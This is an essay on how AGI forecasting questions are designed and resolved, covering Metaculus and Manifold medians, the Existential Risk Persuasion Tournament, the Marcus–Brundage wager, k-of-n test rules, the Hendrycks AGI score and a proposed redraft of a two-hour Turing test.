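Some of the events were missing because people had not run tests or reported results. On one question, performance had not improved as expected, apparently because nobody had tried. On another, a result met the technical conditions, but the researchers had not submitted it to a journal as the criteria required. The person who wrote many of the overdue AI questions had also promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

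Commenters under Leong's post also looked at Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of yes-or-no forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. One year before resolution, the community's average was 0.145 on 334 questions of all kinds but 0.254 on 13 questions about AI. These scores give some support to one commenter's view that the AGI forecasts were no more informative than a coin flip, but 13 questions are far too few to settle it, and another forecast that Metaculus calculated for the same questions scored 0.107.

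All of this evidence is from 2023 or earlier and mostly concerns short-term questions. It gives little reason to shift the current medians in either direction.

### What to take from the median

The strong question's December median means even odds that a qualifying system will be public by mid-April 2030. In October, the lower quartile was about two and a half years before the median and the upper quartile was about six years after it. When a forecast has such a long tail of later dates, the most likely date is usually earlier than the median, and the average is later.

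Manifold and Metaculus appear to disagree partly because Manifold displays an average and Metaculus a median. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which mirrors the strong question, showed 2036, while the latest Metaculus figure was September 2032. A small chance of a date late in the century can move an average by years. Manifold's market also had only 23 traders.

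The lower quartile is more useful than the median to someone preparing for an early arrival. In October 2026, forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the strong question's criteria would be met by late March 2028, more than two and a half years before their median date.

Combining medians from different questions can also be misleading. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* describes a time when the strong question's median was 2038, eleven years later than the weak question's, although forecasters expected superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. One participant called this an inconsistency that others had already pointed out.

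A smaller version of the puzzle remained in October 2026. The weak question's median was then September 2027, and forecasters expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI, which puts superintelligence in January 2030. That is ten months before the strong question's median at the time, so the forecasts appear to place superintelligence before a system that could build a model car.

Medians don't add up in this way, though. When two uncertain periods both have long tails, the median of their total is usually longer than the sum of their medians. Only 357 people had forecast the interval, compared with 1,800 on the weak question, so the two groups may also have had different views. The calculation justifies a closer look at the forecasts, but it doesn't prove that anyone holds contradictory beliefs.

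An early median also doesn't mean that forecasters expect AI to transform the economy soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. As Gil argues, a forecast about a stand-in is useful only as far as the stand-in tracks what people care about. Media reports are a good stand-in for the result of a presidential election because the two almost always agree, but the AGI bundles have no similar record of agreeing with the outcomes they stand in for.

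Past movements of the median are a poor guide to future ones. In 2023 someone fitted a straight line to the strong question's forecasts, which had been getting earlier by about 5.5 years per calendar year, and calculated that the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A second line, fitted only to forecasts since 2022, gave 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without a resolution, and in late October 2025 the median was June 2033. Forecasters who expect the median to keep getting earlier have a reason to move their own dates immediately, so a trend in old forecasts is not in itself a reason to expect the trend to continue.

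## Writing a bundle that lasts

Someone writing a new AGI question can depart from the two on Metaculus. Other authors have changed the tests, let a system fail some of them, added up scores, or relied on one hard test or an expert's opinion.

### A bundle without a robot

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests) and 89 experts forecast questions about threats to humanity. One question was when the first unified AI system meeting four conditions would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The system had to:

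- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions from diverse fields with "high competency"
- solve interview-level APPS problems with "high competency"
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* with no more than 100 hours of real-time play.

This is roughly the strong question with the video game in place of the model car. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar ranks it as harder than the weak question and easier than the strong one. That ranking is probably right in practice, but a system could in theory build the car and still fail the game.

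The tournament also included a question with no tests, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Group | Date of the four-test system (90% range) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
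| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

When the tournament's forecasts closed in October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. The superforecasters expected an AI to pass their bundle 20 years later than Metaculus expected one to pass a harder bundle.

They have since turned out to have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, while AI experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. This is a good reason to distrust the 2060 date.

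The superforecasters also thought the bundle would be much easier to meet than AGI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly.

The institute did not want to wait decades to reward good forecasts, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions. Forecasters earn points for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so they can get a score even if nobody ever runs the tests. But a forecaster with good reasons to disagree with everyone else gains nothing by reporting that view.

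### The Marcus–Brundage wager

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet on what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

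At those odds, the bet would be fair for Brundage only if he had about a 91% chance of winning. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

Marcus and Brundage choose the judges of their bet together, and the judges can take months to decide. The judges can count a task that no AI has attempted if an AI could have done it at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Using ten entirely separate systems would not be enough, but developers may adapt a system to a task. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics partly so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

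The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Under the feasibility rule, however, the lack of a demonstration doesn't mean that AI can't do the task. The last column below is an estimate of how the judges might view GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | Status for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and discuss it accurately | Plausible, but needs a test on unseen films |
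| Do the same for a new novel | Probably feasible |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Probably feasible if the harness checks sources |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Good evidence from turn-based puzzles, less from fast games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible if the harness looks up every case |
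| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear, because "bug-free" is a very strict standard |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | No good evidence |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help | No good evidence for Astra itself |
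| Turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Strong evidence, but no result on the agreed test |

The evidence on the last two tasks comes from the same event. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny on 10 September. Any discovery would therefore be credited to a different system from the formalization, but the wager allows some mixing of systems.

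If AI can do the first six tasks and the last one, Brundage needs one more. The bet could then depend on whether the proof is correct and whether the judges think a mathematical proof is a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair for the books, screenplays and discoveries, which hardly any human could produce. Brundage would lose the bet if a system could do most people's jobs but failed those three tasks.

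The proof task also has a strict rule. After a mathematician raised concerns, the bettors clarified that an AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers. An AI with a 95% chance on each paper would do that only about 36% of the time. It is easier to agree on such a clarification in a private bet between two people than on a question with 1,900 forecasters.

### Eight of ten or all ten

Marcus (2022) used this kind of rule earlier, in a $100,000 bet he offered Elon Musk that required AGI to meet at least three of five conditions. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong question, made a bet with a lower threshold. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and his partner would lose if more than one of several milestones, including a dishwashing robot and a high score on APPS, occurred by the end of 2025. A low threshold like this gives early warning of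 progress, while meeting a high one is better evidence of generality.

These are all "k of n" rules, in which a system must pass at least k of n tests. The table shows how much the threshold matters when ten tests are independent and equally difficult.

| Chance of passing each test | Passes all ten | Passes at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
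| 95% | 60% | 99% |

If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Its chance of passing at least eight is about 93% (35% for all ten, 39% for exactly nine and 19% for exactly eight). If the system always passed or failed all the tests together, both chances would be 90%. Real tests are probably correlated to some degree, so the difference between the two rules is likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

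The looser rule also works better when tests are missing. Suppose a system still has a 90% chance of passing each test, but nobody can run one of the ten. The system can no longer pass all ten, but it has a 77% chance of passing at least eight of the remaining nine. If two tests are missing, the chance falls to 43%, because the system has to pass all eight that remain. If three are missing, it can't pass enough tests to meet even the looser rule.

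The drawback of a "k of n" rule is that a system can skip the tests it does worst on. If the strong question required any three of its four components, a language model could qualify without a robot. That would suit an author interested in office work but defeat the purpose of including the car test. An author can avoid this by making the essential tests compulsory and allowing failures only among the rest.

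### Adding up a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a score instead of a list of tests to pass. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts tests of human mental abilities and groups them into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, with a score of 100% meaning AGI. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each, including science and history.

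The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The score leaves out physical skills.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
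| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the definition's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores, still listed only these two models. Under the method, anyone can score a newer model using the best tests available at the time. This avoids relying on outdated benchmarks, but two testers could choose different tests and get different totals.

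The main criticism is of the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. A system with no long-term memory storage loses only 10 points, and it can make up nine of them by scoring 90% on speed.

This happens because the total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so strength in one domain compensates for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because a zero in any domain makes the whole product zero. Requiring a minimum score in each domain would be easier to understand than either mean.

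A high pass mark also solves most of the problem. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a score above 95% as AGI. A system with no long-term memory storage can't get more than 90%, and a system must score more than 5 points in every domain to pass. The criticism matters much more when someone reads a score of 57% as "more than halfway to AGI".

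Equal weights are also only one option. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensory or motor ability would get 50% on that measure.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the score of Hendrycks and colleagues for fixing its domains in advance, which prevents a developer from counting only the favourable ones. But it objects that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on prompts. A model might plan well when told to but never plan unasked. A question that uses the score would need a rule about prompting.

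### One hard test or an expert's verdict

Barnett replaced a bundle with one long Turing test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a different single test, based on work. A judge designs a job that takes several days on a computer with internet access, and keeps it secret until the test. The system might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

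Developers can't train for an unknown job as they can for a published exam. The test also covers learning over several days, which neither Metaculus bundle does. But a system that can run a call centre might be a poor accountant, so an author would need several jobs to test generality, which would make the test a bundle again. The test would also be expensive. Three eight-hour days with five human workers and three judges would take 192 person-hours, or $19,200 at $100 an hour.

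Asking an expert takes much less work than running a bundle of tests, but the expert can die, lose interest or change their definition of AGI. The tournament's Bostrom question depended only on Nick Bostrom's opinion. He was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, yet forecasters gave at least a 75% chance that he would have affirmed that AGI exists by then. They evidently didn't treat his lifespan as an obstacle.

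Hadshar reports that the spread of AI experts' forecasts on the Bostrom question roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread fell by 42%. Only five AI experts gave probabilities, so this is weak evidence that the question was unusually hard to interpret.

A panel depends less on one person but still needs written rules. Forrester's analysts published three criteria for AGI in 2025: self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. In September 2026 they judged Astra "just barely over the thresholds" for two and called collaboration "the thin leg", but still declared that AGI had arrived. That would have surprised a forecaster who expected AGI to require a clear pass on all three.

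One Manifold market on the year of AGI relies on its creator's judgment and a growing list of answers to traders' questions. The creator asked people not to trade until the definition was clear. Because the creator was also betting, they promised to explain their reasoning and hand over the final decision if necessary. This approach can handle unexpected cases, but traders have to trust the creator.

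| Design | A test saturates | A test disappears | Nobody runs a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's bundle | New systems can pass, but laboratories may stop reporting scores | The question may never resolve | The question stays open, though reciprocal scoring still works |
| Eight of ten (the wager) | The task counts towards the eight | Judges can check the task in another way | Judges decide whether success was feasible |
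| Hendrycks score | The domain keeps its full 10 points | Testers choose another test of the same ability | Nobody has a new score to use |
| Single hard test | A judge can set harder questions or a new job | No other test can replace it unless the rules name one | The question stays open |
| Expert or panel | Experts can give the test less weight | Experts use other evidence | Experts can decide without it |

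### A drafting procedure

An author can combine the best features of these designs. The following procedure deals with the most likely problems before forecasting begins.

1. State the intent. One sentence should explain what the forecast is for, so that a resolver can tell a harmless technicality from a real failure. A narrower milestone may be enough. The AI Futures Project, for instance, forecasts an "automated coder" that could replace the human programmers at an AI company, as Lee explains.
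2. Choose tests with an owner and a budget. Somebody should agree to run each test and have the money to do so. If nobody will, the author should choose a different test.
3. Name a substitute for each test. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, does this in a forecast about software agents, which relies on the evaluator METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations". It would be safer to rank the sources, because METR and another evaluator could disagree.
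4. Fix the harness and training-data rules. The criteria should specify what software, tools, instructions and human help a system may use, and how many attempts it gets. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC Prize's games show how much depends on this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports complaints that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimized prompts. An author should restrict training data only if a resolver can check it, and otherwise use new test questions.
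5. Set a date for review. The review can replace a broken link or an organizer who has left. If the test no longer serves its purpose, the author should open a second question and leave the first one's meaning alone.
6. Name the resolver. The criteria should also name a replacement, exclude people with a financial interest in the answer, and explain how the resolver will settle disagreements.
7. Say what happens if no one runs the test. The question could stay open, go to a panel, drop the component or end in annulment, as a few Metaculus questions have. Forecasters can allow for any of these if they know which one applies.

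### Redrafting the two-hour Turing test

The strong question's Turing test is a good candidate for this procedure. The criteria on Metaculus require a system that can "reliably pass", yet they accept a single success and don't set a number of judges. A new version for a question that opens in 2027 could read:

> This component tests whether an AI system can hold a long conversation as well as an educated adult. The organizer named below has $60,000 to test one system a year from 2028 to 2030, chosen by the resolvers. Forty judges, each with at least a year's experience of testing language models, spend two hours in parallel chats with the system and a different human participant, using text, images and audio. The human participants answer as if they were software copies of themselves. The organizer's software corrects spelling and delays fast replies in both chats. The system passes if at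 least 16 judges pick it as the human participant. The organizer publishes the model version, instructions and harness before the first conversation, after which nobody may help the system, and later publishes every result. The system must use the same version and harness for the other components, apart from the controls each test needs. It may have trained on any data except the judges' plans for this test. A pass in the test for Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet also counts. Three resolvers, named below with their replacements, decide by majority. None of them may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. On 1 December 2028 they will review the arrangements, and may replace the organizer or the software but not change the pass mark or the length of the conversations. If nobody has held either test by 31 December 2030, this component is dropped and the other three decide the question.

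Each test would take 160 person-hours, or $16,000 at $100 an hour. Three would cost $48,000, which leaves $12,000 for software and organization.

The pass mark is 40% of judges because even a perfect imitator would sometimes be unlucky. If it had a 50% chance of fooling each judge, it would pass about 92% of the time. A much weaker system, with a 25% chance, would pass less than 3% of the time. The limit on attempts matters because, over three yearly tests, systems that weak would have about an 8% chance of at least one pass.

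The rule about software copies comes from the creator of the Manifold market, after a trader objected that an honest AI would admit to being an AI. If the humans also claim to be software, a judge learns nothing by asking "Are you human?" The system still has to follow jokes, remember what it said an hour earlier and give a consistent account of a life, but it doesn't have to deceive anyone about the exercise. The corrected spelling and delayed replies also keep judges from relying on typing habits.

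Dropping the component after 2030 is the most debatable choice. It would make the bundle easier, and the question could resolve for a system that nobody had tested in conversation. A panel could decide instead, but it would have little evidence. An author who considered conversation essential should keep the component and raise enough money for more tests.
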